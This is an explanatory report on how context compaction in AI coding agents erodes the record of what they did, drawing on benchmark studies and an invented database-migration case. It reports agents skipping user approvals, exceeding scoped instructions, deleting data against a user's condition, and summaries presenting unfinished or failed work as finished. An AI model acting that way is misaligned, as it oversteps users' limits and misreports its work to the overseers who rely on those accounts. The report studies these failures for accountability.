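# Compacted context and complete records in accounting for what AI agents did

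## How an agent's working context comes to differ from the record of its run

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it calls a tool, such as a command line or a database, reads the result and picks the next step. Some agents run for hours, and their history grows longer than the model can read at once. The usual remedy is context compaction, in which the software around the model replaces the older history with something much shorter, in most cases a summary by the same model, and the agent continues from that. The exact history then survives only in logs, if anyone kept them. People tend to ask about the agent's conduct later, sometimes days later, and by then the text the agent acted on may be very different from the text that shows what it did.

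### The agent loop and the context window

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a typical case, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes its cycle in detail. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The prompt reaches the model as tokens, integers that each stand for a short piece of text. The model then either writes a message to the user, which ends the turn, or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

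A step is one model call and the tool calls that follow from it. A user's request usually takes several steps. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), a University of Washington study of about 4,300 sessions with Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, found an average of 8.8 model calls per request.

Codex sends the entire conversation with every call, and the service treats each call as self-contained. At step 40, the model's only information about steps 1 to 39 is therefore what the harness has put in that step's prompt, called the working context, plus anything the agent can look up again with its tools. In the TraceLab data, the steps that lengthened the working context added about 1,700 tokens on average in Claude Code and about 1,800 in Codex.

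The history cannot grow forever because every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call, counting both what it reads and what it writes. Once the history exceeds the window, the provider rejects the request. There are also reasons to cut the history earlier. Response quality falls as a conversation grows, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, and long histories are expensive. Zhu and colleagues found that rereading earlier context made up 59.5% of the estimated cost of their sessions, even though providers charge roughly a tenth of the normal price for text the model has recently processed.

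### What happens at a compaction

The procedure has four steps, and they are much the same from one product to the next.

1. The working context reaches a threshold. The default is 150,000 tokens in Anthropic's *Compaction*, which documents the feature for developers who build on Claude. Sample code in OpenAI's *Compaction* sets 200,000.
2. The harness, or the provider's server, asks the model for a summary. Anthropic's default prompt gives the purpose as continuity, so that the model can go on with the task, and asks for "the state, next steps, learnings etc."
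3. The summary replaces the history. On Anthropic's interface the server puts it in a special block and drops every message that came before that block.
4. The run goes on. The next model call reads the summary where the history used to be, and new steps pile up behind it until the context reaches the threshold again.

The compaction boundary is the point in the run where a summary replaces earlier context. Harnesses differ in how much they preserve at this boundary. Pi, a coding agent from the company Earendil, keeps about the last 20,000 tokens word for word and summarises only what is older. Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) equates those tokens to roughly 5 to 20 turns. The summarising request is separate from the main conversation and can go to a different model. UK AISI's *Compaction* describes the options in Inspect, the testing framework of the UK government's AI Security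 Institute (AISI). One method summarises the conversation but keeps the system messages and the original input. Others delete old tool results or discard the oldest messages without summarising them.

After a compaction, Claude Code reloads some things from disk, including the main file of project instructions. Rules that apply only to certain folders drop out of the context until the agent next reads a matching file. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* says that, from the conversation itself, "full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning are gone." *How Claude Code works* adds that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, and advises users to put lasting rules in the project file.

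A person also cannot always read what replaces the old history. Pi stores its summary as plain text. Codex now uses an OpenAI service that returns a list of items to replace the old history, and one of them is an encrypted block. Bolin describes it as preserving the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. That may serve the model well, but a user cannot read the block to find out what the agent remembered at that point.

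### How often it happens

Most coding sessions end before any compaction. The TraceLab group has kept collecting sessions since its paper, and SyFI TraceLab's *How many context compactions does a coding session undergo?* covers 8,058 sessions, of which 8.8% had at least one compaction. The paper reported 9.7%, from about half as many sessions. Compaction differs considerably between the two products, a difference that Zhu and colleagues attribute to the shorter context window in Codex.

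| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 5,319 | 2,739 |
| Sessions with at least one compaction | 235 (4.4%) | 477 (17.4%) |
| Average compactions in those sessions | 2.28 | 4.16 |
| Average compactions in all sessions | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Steps per compaction | about 570 | about 181 |

The group's headline average of 3.5 compactions per session covers only the 712 sessions that had any. Across all 8,058 sessions, the average is about 0.3. The last row of the table divides each product's total steps, which come from the SyFI TraceLab overview page, by its number of compactions. That row is more useful for understanding long runs because the per-session figures include many short sessions. In the paper's data, the median session consisted of a single request.

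About 79% of the compactions came after a tool result rather than a user message, so the agent was in the middle of its work and quite possibly nobody was watching.

These counts are inferred from drops in context size, because the public data contain token totals but no message text. A drop counts if it removes at least 64,000 tokens in one step, starts from at least 75% of the session's peak, and is not followed within three steps by a return to 75% of the earlier level. This test would miss a user's manual compaction of a small context, so the true number is probably somewhat higher. The sample is also narrow. It began with the lab's own daily work, and Zhu and colleagues concede that it reflects their particular projects and habits. It has since grown to 52 users, but all of them use coding agents, so it can't be used to estimate how often compaction happens in agents that handle email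 or run a company's database.

The context also shrinks in smaller ways. In the paper's data, 31% of the Codex steps that began with a user message started from a shorter context than the step before, and nearly all of those reductions were too small to count as compactions.

### Three traces of the same run

An agent's run leaves at least three kinds of trace, held by different parties, and compaction directly changes only one of them.

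The working context is the text the model receives at a particular step. The harness rebuilds it for each call, and compaction shortens it. The working context best explains the agent's action at that step because it is the information the model had.

The complete record is a verbatim, ordered store of the run: the instructions, the model's outputs, the tool calls and their results, and the compaction summaries. Compaction need not alter this record. UK AISI notes that in Inspect, compaction affects only the input to the model, while the agent retains the full history. Claude Code also writes each message, tool use and result to a file on the user's machine. The summaries belong in the record because the agent acted partly on them after each compaction. Without them, an investigator who had every original message could reconstruct the events but not what was in the model's context.

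In practice, a product's transcript may not be a complete record. Zhu and colleagues found that the session logs of Claude Code and Codex store user messages, tool calls and tool results as raw text, but store the model's reasoning in encrypted form.

An agent's run also leaves traces in other systems, such as the history in a version control system, which stores successive versions of a project's files, and the logs of databases and web servers. Those systems write their own entries, whatever the harness does with its history. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish similarly between the company that operates an agent and the companies whose tools it uses. The operator generally has access to all of the agent's outputs, while a tool provider sees only the requests that reach its own service. Chan and colleagues suggest that the operator's logs are better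 for understanding how a tool affected the agent's behaviour, and the provider's logs for understanding the tool's impact.

A database log might show that a certain account deleted a table at 14:07. It would not normally show which instruction led to the deletion, or what the agent had read just before. If the agent was working under the user's own login, the log might not even show which of them deleted the table.

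### What accountability means here

Accountability ordinarily covers who must answer for a harm and who pays for it. For the records of AI agents, it has the narrower sense of being able to establish afterwards what an agent did, on whose instruction and on what information, from evidence that does not depend on the agent's word. This comes before the questions of who answers and who pays.

That last condition rules out the agent's closing message to the user, which is the agent's own account. It also rules out a compaction summary, since a model wrote it, usually the same one. Even the complete record contains plenty of such text. If the model wrote "I have backed up the table" at step 212, the record proves only that it wrote the sentence. Evidence of the backup is the command that the harness ran and its result, or the backup file itself. Chan and colleagues make the wider case for such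 evidence, arguing that activity logs let investigators tie an agent's behaviour to specific choices by its user and trace the causes of a harm.

### An invented example

The following case is invented, and later sections come back to it.

A company asks an agent to move its customer records to a new database. In the first message, the user tells the agent not to delete the old table until the user confirms. The agent works for 600 steps of about 2,000 tokens each, or 1.2 million tokens in all. Its harness compacts the context three times, once after every 300,000 tokens of new history, each time replacing the whole conversation so far with a summary of about 3,000 tokens. Two days later, the old table no longer exists.

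| Steps | What stands for the earlier steps | Working context at the end of the stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 1–150 | Nothing yet to replace | 300,000 tokens |
| 151–300 | Summary 1, covering steps 1–150 | 303,000 tokens |
| 301–450 | Summary 2, covering steps 1–300 | 303,000 tokens |
| 451–600 | Summary 3, covering steps 1–450 | 303,000 tokens |

From step 451 onwards, 3,000 tokens replace 900,000 in the agent's context. The model wrote summary 2 from summary 1 and the 150 steps that followed, and summary 3 from summary 2 and the next 150 steps. The user's instruction about the old table would still be in the agent's context at the end only if all three summaries had kept it.

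This run is long but not extreme by the standards of the TraceLab data, where nine sessions in ten had no more than 135 steps that followed a tool result and one in a hundred had more than about 1,100. One compaction per 200 steps is close to the Codex rate. Because the model rereads its context at every step, 600 steps without compaction would require about 360 million tokens of input (2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 600)). Three compactions reduce the total to about 92 million.

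An agent's actions may also be impossible to undo. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it so the user can reverse the edit, but Anthropic says the tool cannot do this for actions on remote databases.

An investigator would want to know:

- Did the agent delete the table, or did a colleague or a scheduled clean-up job do it in the two days after the run?
- If it was the agent, at which step, with what command and under whose login?
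- What exactly did the user write about the old table, and did any later message change it or look like a confirmation?
- Was the instruction still in the working context when the deletion happened, and in what words?
- What had the agent just read? A tool result that reported the migration as complete, for instance, might have looked like permission.
- Had all the customer records reached the new database by then?
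- What did the agent tell the user at the end, and did that match what it had done?

The old database's log, if it still exists, could probably settle the first two. Checking the new database may help settle the sixth, although the state of the data two days later does not prove its state at the moment of deletion. The others depend on the exact words of messages, summaries and tool results, and compaction had removed most of that text from the working context by step 450.

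## Why a summary good enough to continue a task cannot answer later questions

The agent needs a compaction summary to contain enough information for its next step, while an investigator needs it to answer a question that nobody had asked when the model wrote it. In the invented migration, a summary such as "regions 1 to 6 copied, region 7 next, then compare row counts" would let the agent carry on. It would not tell an investigator what the user had written about the old table.

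Better summaries would answer more later questions but not all of them, because the model has to choose what to keep before it knows what will matter. *KVMem* (2026), a paper on running very long agent sessions on a consumer graphics card, gives the basic argument. If two different histories produce the same summary, but a later question has a different answer in each, nobody can reliably answer that question from the summary alone.

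Later questions come up during a run too. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) examines which parts of its history a coding agent attends to from one user request to the next. Past attention helps predict which parts the agent will use again, but each new request also shifts attention to other parts.

### The counting limit

A summary of S bits can take at most 2^S different values. If more than 2^S histories are possible, some of them must share a summary.

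Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, describe an agent with a tool that tosses a coin and reports the result. If its context is compacted into a summary with a fixed size limit, the agent must eventually lose some of the results, and it will fail if it needs to look up a particular toss. The paper gives no numbers, but with 1,000 fair tosses and a 200-bit summary, there are 2^1000 possible sequences and only 2^200 possible summaries, so each summary stands for 2^800 sequences on average.

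Whether a 200-bit summary of an agent's coin tosses is enough depends on its use. If the agent only has to keep tossing until it has 600 heads, it needs just the running count, which fits in 10 bits. If someone later asks how toss 617 came out, 200 bits is far too few, unless the question was known when the summary was written, in which case one bit would have been enough.

The obvious way to use the 200 bits is to store the first 200 tosses and guess the rest, which gives the right answer for about 600 tosses in 1,000. A cleverer code can do better by storing an approximate version of the whole sequence. Rate–distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with approximate storage, gives the limit for fair coin tosses:

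R = 1 − H(D), where H(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D)

R is the number of bits stored per toss, and D is the share of tosses that the reader gets wrong. H(D), the binary entropy, measures in bits the uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome with probability D. Here R is 200/1,000 = 0.2, so the formula R = 1 − H(D) gives H(D) = 0.8 and D of about 0.243. Even with the best possible code, the reader can recall a randomly chosen toss correctly at most about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Reaching 89% would take 500 bits, and 97% would take about 800.

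Ambainis, Nayak and colleagues prove the same bound in *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata* for a stricter requirement, that the reader can recover each toss with the stated accuracy. They also show that some codes come very close to the bound. Before reading the summary, the reader has one bit of uncertainty about each toss. If the summary lets the reader guess a toss with accuracy p, that uncertainty falls to H(p), so the summary must contain at least 1 − H(p) bits about the toss. The tosses are independent, so these amounts add up, and their total cannot exceed the length of the summary. According to *Quantum Proofs for Classical Theorems* (2009), the argument still holds when the accuracy differs from toss to toss. A code can therefore be more accurate on some tosses than on others, but its average accuracy cannot exceed 76%.

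### Compaction as a one-way message

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning from coin tosses to any kind of history and question. It connects compaction to an older problem in computer science, in which Alice holds some data and Bob holds a question about it. Alice sends Bob one message without knowing his question, and Bob must answer from it. The one-way communication complexity of the problem is the length of the shortest message that keeps Bob's error below a chosen level.

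In compaction, Alice is the model that writes the summary and Bob is the model that reads it later. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the smallest summary that keeps errors below a given level is exactly as long as Alice's shortest message. This holds because both problems consist of the same two functions, one that turns the history into a message and one that turns the message and a question into an answer. Any known lower limit on the length of Alice's message therefore also applies to the summary, however capable the model that reads it.

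The main example is an agent that scans a codebase and notes which outside software packages it uses. Later the user asks whether any of them appears on a list of packages with known security holes. Because the list could name any package, the summary has to identify the whole set. For N packages out of U possible ones, that takes at least N log₂(U/N) bits. With 500 packages out of a million, the minimum is about 5,500 bits, or under a kilobyte. That is small enough to keep for one question, but a long run contains many such sets, and the model cannot predict which one someone will ask about.

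The result also lets researchers measure how far a real product falls short of the best possible summary. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service, running Claude Opus 4.8, a list of 15,000 web addresses. The prompt said the summary would be used only to answer whether a given address had been on the list. The service returned about 14,000 bits of text describing the list in general terms. In three trials, the model then got 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the questions wrong, no better than guessing. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure for testing whether an item is in a set, would have erred on about a third at the same size, and the theoretical minimum is about a quarter. With the full list still in context, the model erred on 2%. The test covers one service and one unusual workload, but it shows that a model's prose summary can preserve much less useful information than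 its length allows, even when the model has been told what kind of question to expect.

The theorem has limits as a guide to real runs. It covers a single compaction, although further compactions can only lose more information. It considers only how much information a summary can hold, so a language model may be unable to write an adequate summary even at a length that suffices in principle. It also assumes that the person asking has not seen the summary, whereas an investigator may read it first and then ask about whatever is missing. The lower limits on summary length still hold in that case, since the investigator could ignore the summary, but Tirmazi and colleagues leave open how much longer the summary would have to be.

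### Real histories are easier to compress

Coin tosses are a worst case because no toss helps to predict another. An agent's history is full of repetition, such as the same file read several times, boilerplate in command output, and long reports of passing tests. It compresses far better than random data, so the 76% figure does not apply directly to a coding session.

Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, apply rate–distortion theory to every kind of memory that language models use, from agents' summaries to the numerical state inside the model. In their account, the achievable compression depends on how much information the answer requires. The gist of a document compresses well, and exact lookup compresses poorly. They give a lower bound on the probability of a wrong answer when the memory holds B bits:

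P(error) ≥ (H(Y|Q) − B − 1) / log₂|Y|

H(Y|Q) is the uncertainty about the answer once the question is known, and |Y| is the number of possible answers. If all 1,000 tosses must be recovered from 200 bits, the bound gives an error of at least 80%. For a single toss the bound is negative, which rules nothing out, so the coin-toss limit above is more informative. Colaco and Lahjouji also put the number of extra bits needed when the question is unknown at the entropy of the question. That is much too low for the coin tosses. A thousand equally likely questions have an entropy of about 10 bits, but being certain of answering any of them takes 1,000 bits rather than one.

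In their experiment, a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, read a long document in pieces, with twelve facts spread through it. When each summary overwrote the model's memory, the model later recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts, and it did worst when compaction was most frequent. When the system kept the pieces and retrieved the relevant one for each question, recall was about 95%. Frontier models write much better summaries than a model of this size, so the gap between the two methods matters more than the exact percentages.

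Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tested a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on denser material. They had it reduce 2,000 facts about drugs from 111,000 characters to 3,000. Afterwards it answered 40% of their questions correctly and replied that it did not have the information for the other 60%. If it could answer correctly about 40% of all 2,000 facts, the summary would have to hold 800 facts in fewer than four characters each, so the 40% probably depends on which facts they asked about.

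An agent's run contains some material of this dense kind, such as record identifiers, the order of commands and the exact arguments of a deletion. But much of what an investigator wants is short. The user's sentence about the old table would take up perhaps 20 tokens, which fits easily in a 3,000-token summary. Whether the summary includes it depends on what the model selects, and finding that out requires experiments.

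### Task scores barely register the loss

The most direct evidence comes from Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. They used the same harness throughout, the open-source coding agent OpenCode, and varied only the model and the compaction. Two of the four models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, can read about a million tokens at once, while the older GPT-5.3-Codex can read 400,000. The fourth, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, compacted so rarely that little can be learned from its results.

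The tasks, which take agents hours, came from three benchmarks. In PaperBench, an agent writes code to reproduce a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it gets a program that it can run but not read, and writes an equivalent from scratch. In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours and one graphics processor to improve a small language model.

The first experiment varied the point at which compaction starts, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. At the highest, no model averaged more than two compactions per run. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest setting and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards, while its ProgramBench scores stayed about the same. The PostTrainBench results were too noisy to support a conclusion.

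Then they held the threshold at 160,000 tokens and compared five compaction methods.

| Method | What it does | PaperBench result |
|---|---|---|
| Default summary | The same model summarises the whole history | GPT-5.4: 0.59; GPT-5.3-Codex: 0.38 |
| Pruning | Also replaces older tool results with a placeholder | Close to the default for all models |
| Saving to a file | Also writes the full history to disk and puts the file's location in the summary | Close to the default for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4; GPT-5.3-Codex fell to about 0.24 |
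| Clearing reasoning | Removes the model's older reasoning before summarising | GPT-5.4 fell to 0.43; no drop for the others |
| Smaller summariser | Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the summary | GPT-5.4 fell to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex to 0.18; Opus 4.6 was about level |

No method clearly beat the default on any of the three benchmarks. The third row matters most here because the saved file held every message, tool call and result, which is close to a complete record. The agent could open this file at any time, but its score did not improve. For GPT-5.3-Codex the score fell, though the size of the drop is uncertain because the test used three papers with two runs each.

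Graders look only at the finished work, so a builder who goes by their scores has little reason to save a complete record. The record takes up space, may hold private data, and doesn't help the agent do better. But it could show an investigator the user's exact words and the command that deleted a table.

Belcak and colleagues found much the same when they forced far more frequent compaction by capping contexts at between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens. Across six benchmarks of long tasks, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 changed by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points, and that of the newer GPT 5.6 Sol by between −3.3 and +4.4. They estimate that the shorter contexts would cut costs by a factor of two to nine. They accept that some tasks need the old history, and propose that the harness keep every message and let the agent look things up. A record would raise scores on such tasks, but few of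 the benchmarks in these studies seem to be of that kind.

### What files on disk preserve

Benchmark scores hold up well after compaction because a coding agent's progress is mostly in its files, which compaction doesn't change. Salle and colleagues call today's benchmarks compaction-friendly because the goal never changes and the agent can recover most of what it needs by rereading its own work.

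Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, measured how much the files contribute. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts and stopped one successful run of each a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through. A model then compressed the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent resumed with this summary, the original task instruction word for word, and only as many actions as the original run had left. Averaged over twelve summarising models, it completed 56.7% of the tasks. With the best summariser, Claude Opus 5, it completed 68.5%.

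The agent also did the coding tasks with no summary, starting in one version from the original files and in the other from the files as they stood at the stopping point.

| Success rate when stopped at | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original files, no summary | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
| Coding, files so far, no summary | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Coding, files so far and a summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |
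| Web search, with a summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |

Late in a coding task, the files alone raised the agent's score from 15.6% to 71.9%. The summary added another 14 points, which Chen and colleagues attribute to information missing from the files, such as earlier decisions and rejected alternatives. In web search, by contrast, the evidence an agent gathers exists mostly in its context, so later compaction put more of it at risk.

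These losses are much larger than those in the other two studies, probably because of the cap on actions. An agent that has forgotten something can often find it again, but here it ran out of actions. In the failed runs where the summary had omitted something critical, the agent was 18 percentage points more likely to repeat work it had already done.

Files also help only if the agent opens them. *CliffCompaction* (2026) compares compaction methods on fixes for real software bugs. With methods that simply deleted old tool results, the agent reread about four to five more files per task than it did with its full history. With an ordinary summary, it took only 1.26 extra steps in total. The paper's explanation is that a plausible paraphrase makes missing information hard to notice, so the agent doesn't go back to the source.

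Files partly substitute for a record when someone is trying to establish what happened. They show what the agent built, but usually not an approach it tried and abandoned, a command that left nothing behind, or a message in which the user set a limit on the work.

### Instructions about how to work

Summaries are most likely to drop that last category. ProgramBench's opening message contains three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. In Salle and colleagues' setup, the summary replaced that message along with everything else, so a rule survived only if the summary restated it. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary, 1.93 after the tenth, and 2.65 after the thirtieth. Each summary builds on the one before, so a lost rule does not come back.

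Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Claude Sonnet 5 counted the omissions. One of the researchers checked 110 summaries by hand without seeing Sonnet's verdicts and mostly agreed with them. Where they differed, Sonnet had usually undercounted the omissions, so the true averages may be slightly higher.

The summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but it framed the whole job as collecting information "helpful for continuing the conversation", and Salle and colleagues suspect that models optimise for that goal. An agent can continue the task without the rule against using the internet, but it can't be relied on to stay within the rules. These runs provide no evidence that losing the rules caused cheating, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

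Real sessions show a similar pattern. Salle and colleagues took 44 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of people's work with coding agents, and extracted 269 constraints that users had set before a compaction. The next summary preserved 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the feature requirements, which describe what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The sample is small and comes from a single product, Claude Code, and the overall loss was 24.5% rather than 19% when a second model judged it. The difference between the categories is large enough that neither problem is likely to explain it.

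In the invented migration, the user tells the agent not to delete the old table until the user confirms. Summaries lose this kind of instruction most often. Harnesses can protect it by keeping the first message word for word, as one of Inspect's methods does. This would have preserved the ProgramBench rules, but it would not protect an instruction that the user adds at step 200.

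## How compaction summaries come to misstate what happened

A compaction summary can leave things out and still be accurate, but some also contain false statements, for example that a job finished when it had crashed, or that the user asked for something they never mentioned. For anyone reconstructing a run, a false statement is worse than a gap, because a reader who notices a gap may look for the missing information but has no reason to check a false statement that is stated with certainty.

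One cause is the prompt that requests the summary. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) collected 29 of the prompts that widely used agent systems send to the summarising model. Of these, 21 call for decisions or next steps as well as an account of what happened. OpenClaw's prompt, for example, requires headings for decisions, open to-do items and pending requests from the user. The model therefore has to work out where the task stands and what should come next. It writes its conclusions into the same list as the facts, so the agent that continues from the list can't tell them apart.

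The documented errors arise in five main ways, and some cases involve more than one.

### Attempts recorded as results

Tamba (2026), in *Compaction as Epistemic Failure*, describes summaries in Claude Code that reported unfinished work as finished. The errors began with commands that timed out. A program that finishes normally returns an exit code of 0, but if the system terminates it, the code is usually 143, which is 128 plus 15, the number of the termination signal.

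Daniel Vaughan's account of the paper gives the sequence:

1. The agent ran a long script that printed progress lines to the terminal.
2. The command timed out, and the system killed it with exit code 143 before the script had saved any successful results.
3. At the next compaction, the model recorded the iterations that had appeared in the terminal as completed. The output file contained no successful entries and eleven HTTP 400 errors, the code that a web server returns when it rejects a request as invalid.
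4. A later session started from this summary and treated the claim as established. The earlier session had run on Claude Opus 4.7 and the later one on Opus 4.6, so a different model did not catch the error either.
5. The claim then spread to chat interfaces and other programs that relied on the session.

According to Tamba, the summary treats text that appeared in the terminal as equivalent to data saved on disk. The exit code would have shown the difference. Without it, an accurate observation that the script had printed certain lines became a false claim about the outcome, which shows that omitting a single qualifier can make a summary false.

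The evidence consists of four instances from one 48-hour workflow, and Tamba doesn't estimate how often this happens. But the conditions are ordinary: a command that prints its progress before saving its work, a timeout, and a compaction before anyone checks the output file. In the invented migration, a copying script might print "region 7 done", then time out before saving the records. An agent that believed every region had been copied would have more reason to delete the old table.

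### Inferences recorded as observations

A summary can also keep a fact but change its status. CompAct-Bench, in which Chen and colleagues interrupted successful runs and had twelve models compress the history, contains an example. The task asked for the name of a girls' school that merged with a boys' school in the 1990s to form a school with a Latin name. In its last step before the compaction boundary, the agent found Emmanuel College in Warrnambool, Australia, formed in 1991 from St Ann's College and a Christian Brothers' school. The match was doubtful because Emmanuel is a Hebrew name. In the original run, the agent kept searching and eventually found Veritas College in South Africa, which led it to the correct answer, the Convent of Our Lady of Mercy.

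All twelve models summarised the same history. GLM 5.3 Flash put Emmanuel College under the heading "Answer Identified", and HY3 wrote that earlier searches had confirmed it "as the unique match". The agent submitted St Ann's College after two actions when it continued from the summary by GLM, and did the same with the one by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro. Several other models noted the problem with the name, and with their summaries the agent searched for longer but mostly settled on another wrong school. Only two of the twelve summaries led to the right answer, and with one of those the agent found a web page that reproduced the benchmark question.

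Chen and colleagues also measured such errors across the whole benchmark. Before seeing any summary, a model listed what the agent needed to know at each boundary, about 28 items per task. It then checked each summary against the list. The summaries preserved 69.1% of the items, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%.

In one type of error, premature commitment, the summary presents an open hypothesis as settled. This occurred in 56.7% of the failed runs that ended before the agent had used up its actions, and in 46.0% of those that ran out of actions. The difference is consistent with a false sense of certainty making agents stop early. But Chen and colleagues calculated these shares for failed runs only, so they do not show how much premature commitment raises the chance of failure.

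### Instructions widened or reworded

*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from Princeton, reports a case in which an agent had to fix a bug by removing calls to a function from a.py while keeping those in b.py. The agent had finished with a.py when compaction began. The summary described the remaining task as removing the function from "everywhere". The agent did so and broke the code.

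Min and Chen found a similar loss of scope in a task about text messages. The user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". In the summary, this became a to-do item to send the friend the movie list. The agent then sent every title in the user's notes, including ones the friend had not asked for.

The change can be subtler. In another of their tasks, the user kept a habit log that listed each habit with a yes or a no, and wanted a copy of the previous day's log, "except I did not meditate today". The agent should have changed the meditation answer to "no", but the summary recorded a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the line. The task failed in two of three runs. The third run succeeded with the same entry in its summary, so the entry made the mistake more likely but not certain.

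In the migration, a summary could change the user's instruction from "Do not delete the old table until I confirm" to "delete the old table once the migration is complete", which sounds similar but no longer requires the user's confirmation. If the agent then deleted the table without asking, someone who later read only the summary would conclude that the agent had done as it was told.

### Words credited to the wrong speaker

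An agent's history contains text from the user, the model, command output and web pages, usually labeled by source. A prose summary can lose those labels.

In the school task, the agent had added "gold rush town" to one of its search queries and kept using the phrase, although the question does not mention a gold rush. Chen and colleagues found that all twelve summaries presented the phrase as part of the task. Working from some of these summaries, the agent later chose between schools partly by whether the town had had a gold rush. In another task, Qwen 3.7 Plus recorded as a clue that the name of the person it had to find had seven letters. This came from spam web pages, so the agent was treating text from an unknown website as part of its assignment.

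Approvals can go wrong in the same way. One Codex user reported in July 2026 that the agent skipped an approval after a compaction, although the user had told it to wait for approval after every stage of the job. According to the user, the agent had applied its handling of the previous stage's approval to the new stage. This is one person's account, and there is no published history to check it against. If the account is accurate, a similar error in the migration could make the agent treat an approval of something else as permission to delete the table.

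### Items that appear from nowhere

Sometimes the summary contains something that appears nowhere in the history. Chen, Pan and colleagues describe a search for a publication about sideshow performers, one of whom was 18 inches tall. The agent had identified this performer as Tom Thumb, but the summary named Jeffrey Hudson. Hudson was a real seventeenth-century court dwarf, so the name looked plausible, and the agent searched for him and never returned to Tom Thumb.

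In *Cursor's Conversation Summarization BUG*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user says that the command-line agent began looking for files for technology the project did not use. When challenged, the agent blamed a conversation summary that contained invented quotations from the user, including a request to build a program on Amazon's cloud service.

Cursor's staff first suspected that the user was running Claude Code. They later confirmed a known issue in which the summariser made up context, and said that a fix had shipped after the user's version, which dated from late February 2026. They also said that the invented material did not come from other users' conversations. The staff did not examine this conversation, so the details depend on the user's account and the agent's explanation of its own behaviour. Their confirmation makes the general problem credible, but they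 did not say how many people were affected.

### Tracing failures back to a summary

Min and Chen tried to find out how many failures such entries explain. They ran 90 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated apps, three times each. The model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which also wrote the summaries using OpenClaw's prompt. Of the 270 runs, 44 failed. Nine of those failures came from a scenario whose reference solution conflicts with its data, which left 35.

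For each of the 35, language models following a written protocol traced the failed check to the action that caused it, then looked for a summary entry that the action had carried out. They found one in 29 runs. Of these entries, 22 had no support in earlier tool outputs, 3 contradicted those outputs, and only 4 had support. In 15 runs, the entry changed the task's meaning when restating it, as with the movie titles. In 5, it told the agent to report a result that the task did not call for, and in 3 it contradicted a tool output. The other 6 entries either carried forward one of the agent's earlier choices or presented a partial result as complete.

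This is good evidence that agents act on unsupported entries, but weaker evidence that those entries caused the failures. The 35 runs came from only ten task scenarios. Summaries in the study contained about four unsupported decisions or to-do items on average, and most runs succeeded anyway. Some runs would also have failed without compaction. On a separate set of AppWorld tasks, the agent succeeded 84.1% of the time with its full history and 76.8% with ordinary summaries, so most of the failures there would probably have happened anyway. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a task can fail after a compaction that did not contribute to the failure, and recommends blaming compaction only when the preserved trace supports it.

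Chen, Pan and colleagues instead attribute most of the failures in their data, about 90%, to omissions, and the rest to false additions or a mixture of the two. They used much smaller models, and half of their experiments involved web searches, in which the agent has no files to consult. They also counted failures differently. An entry that tells the agent to send the movie list counts as unsupported under Min and Chen's definition, but one could also describe it as a faithful entry with a condition missing.

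### What "unsupported" means

The large shares of unsupported entries in Min and Chen's study can include accurate ones. Min and Chen count an entry as supported only if its content comes from a tool output or the previous summary. They don't count the user's instruction as a source, because in their experiments it stays in the context and the agent can reread it. An entry that accurately restates the user's request therefore counts as unsupported.

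| Part of the summary | Entries | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-do items | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |
| All | 26,881 | 17.9% |

These figures for unsupported entries are upper limits, because the model that judged the entries also tended to reject supported ones. Even so, nearly everything the summary reports about tool results has a source, while most of what it says about what the user wants or what the agent should do next is the summarising model's own interpretation.

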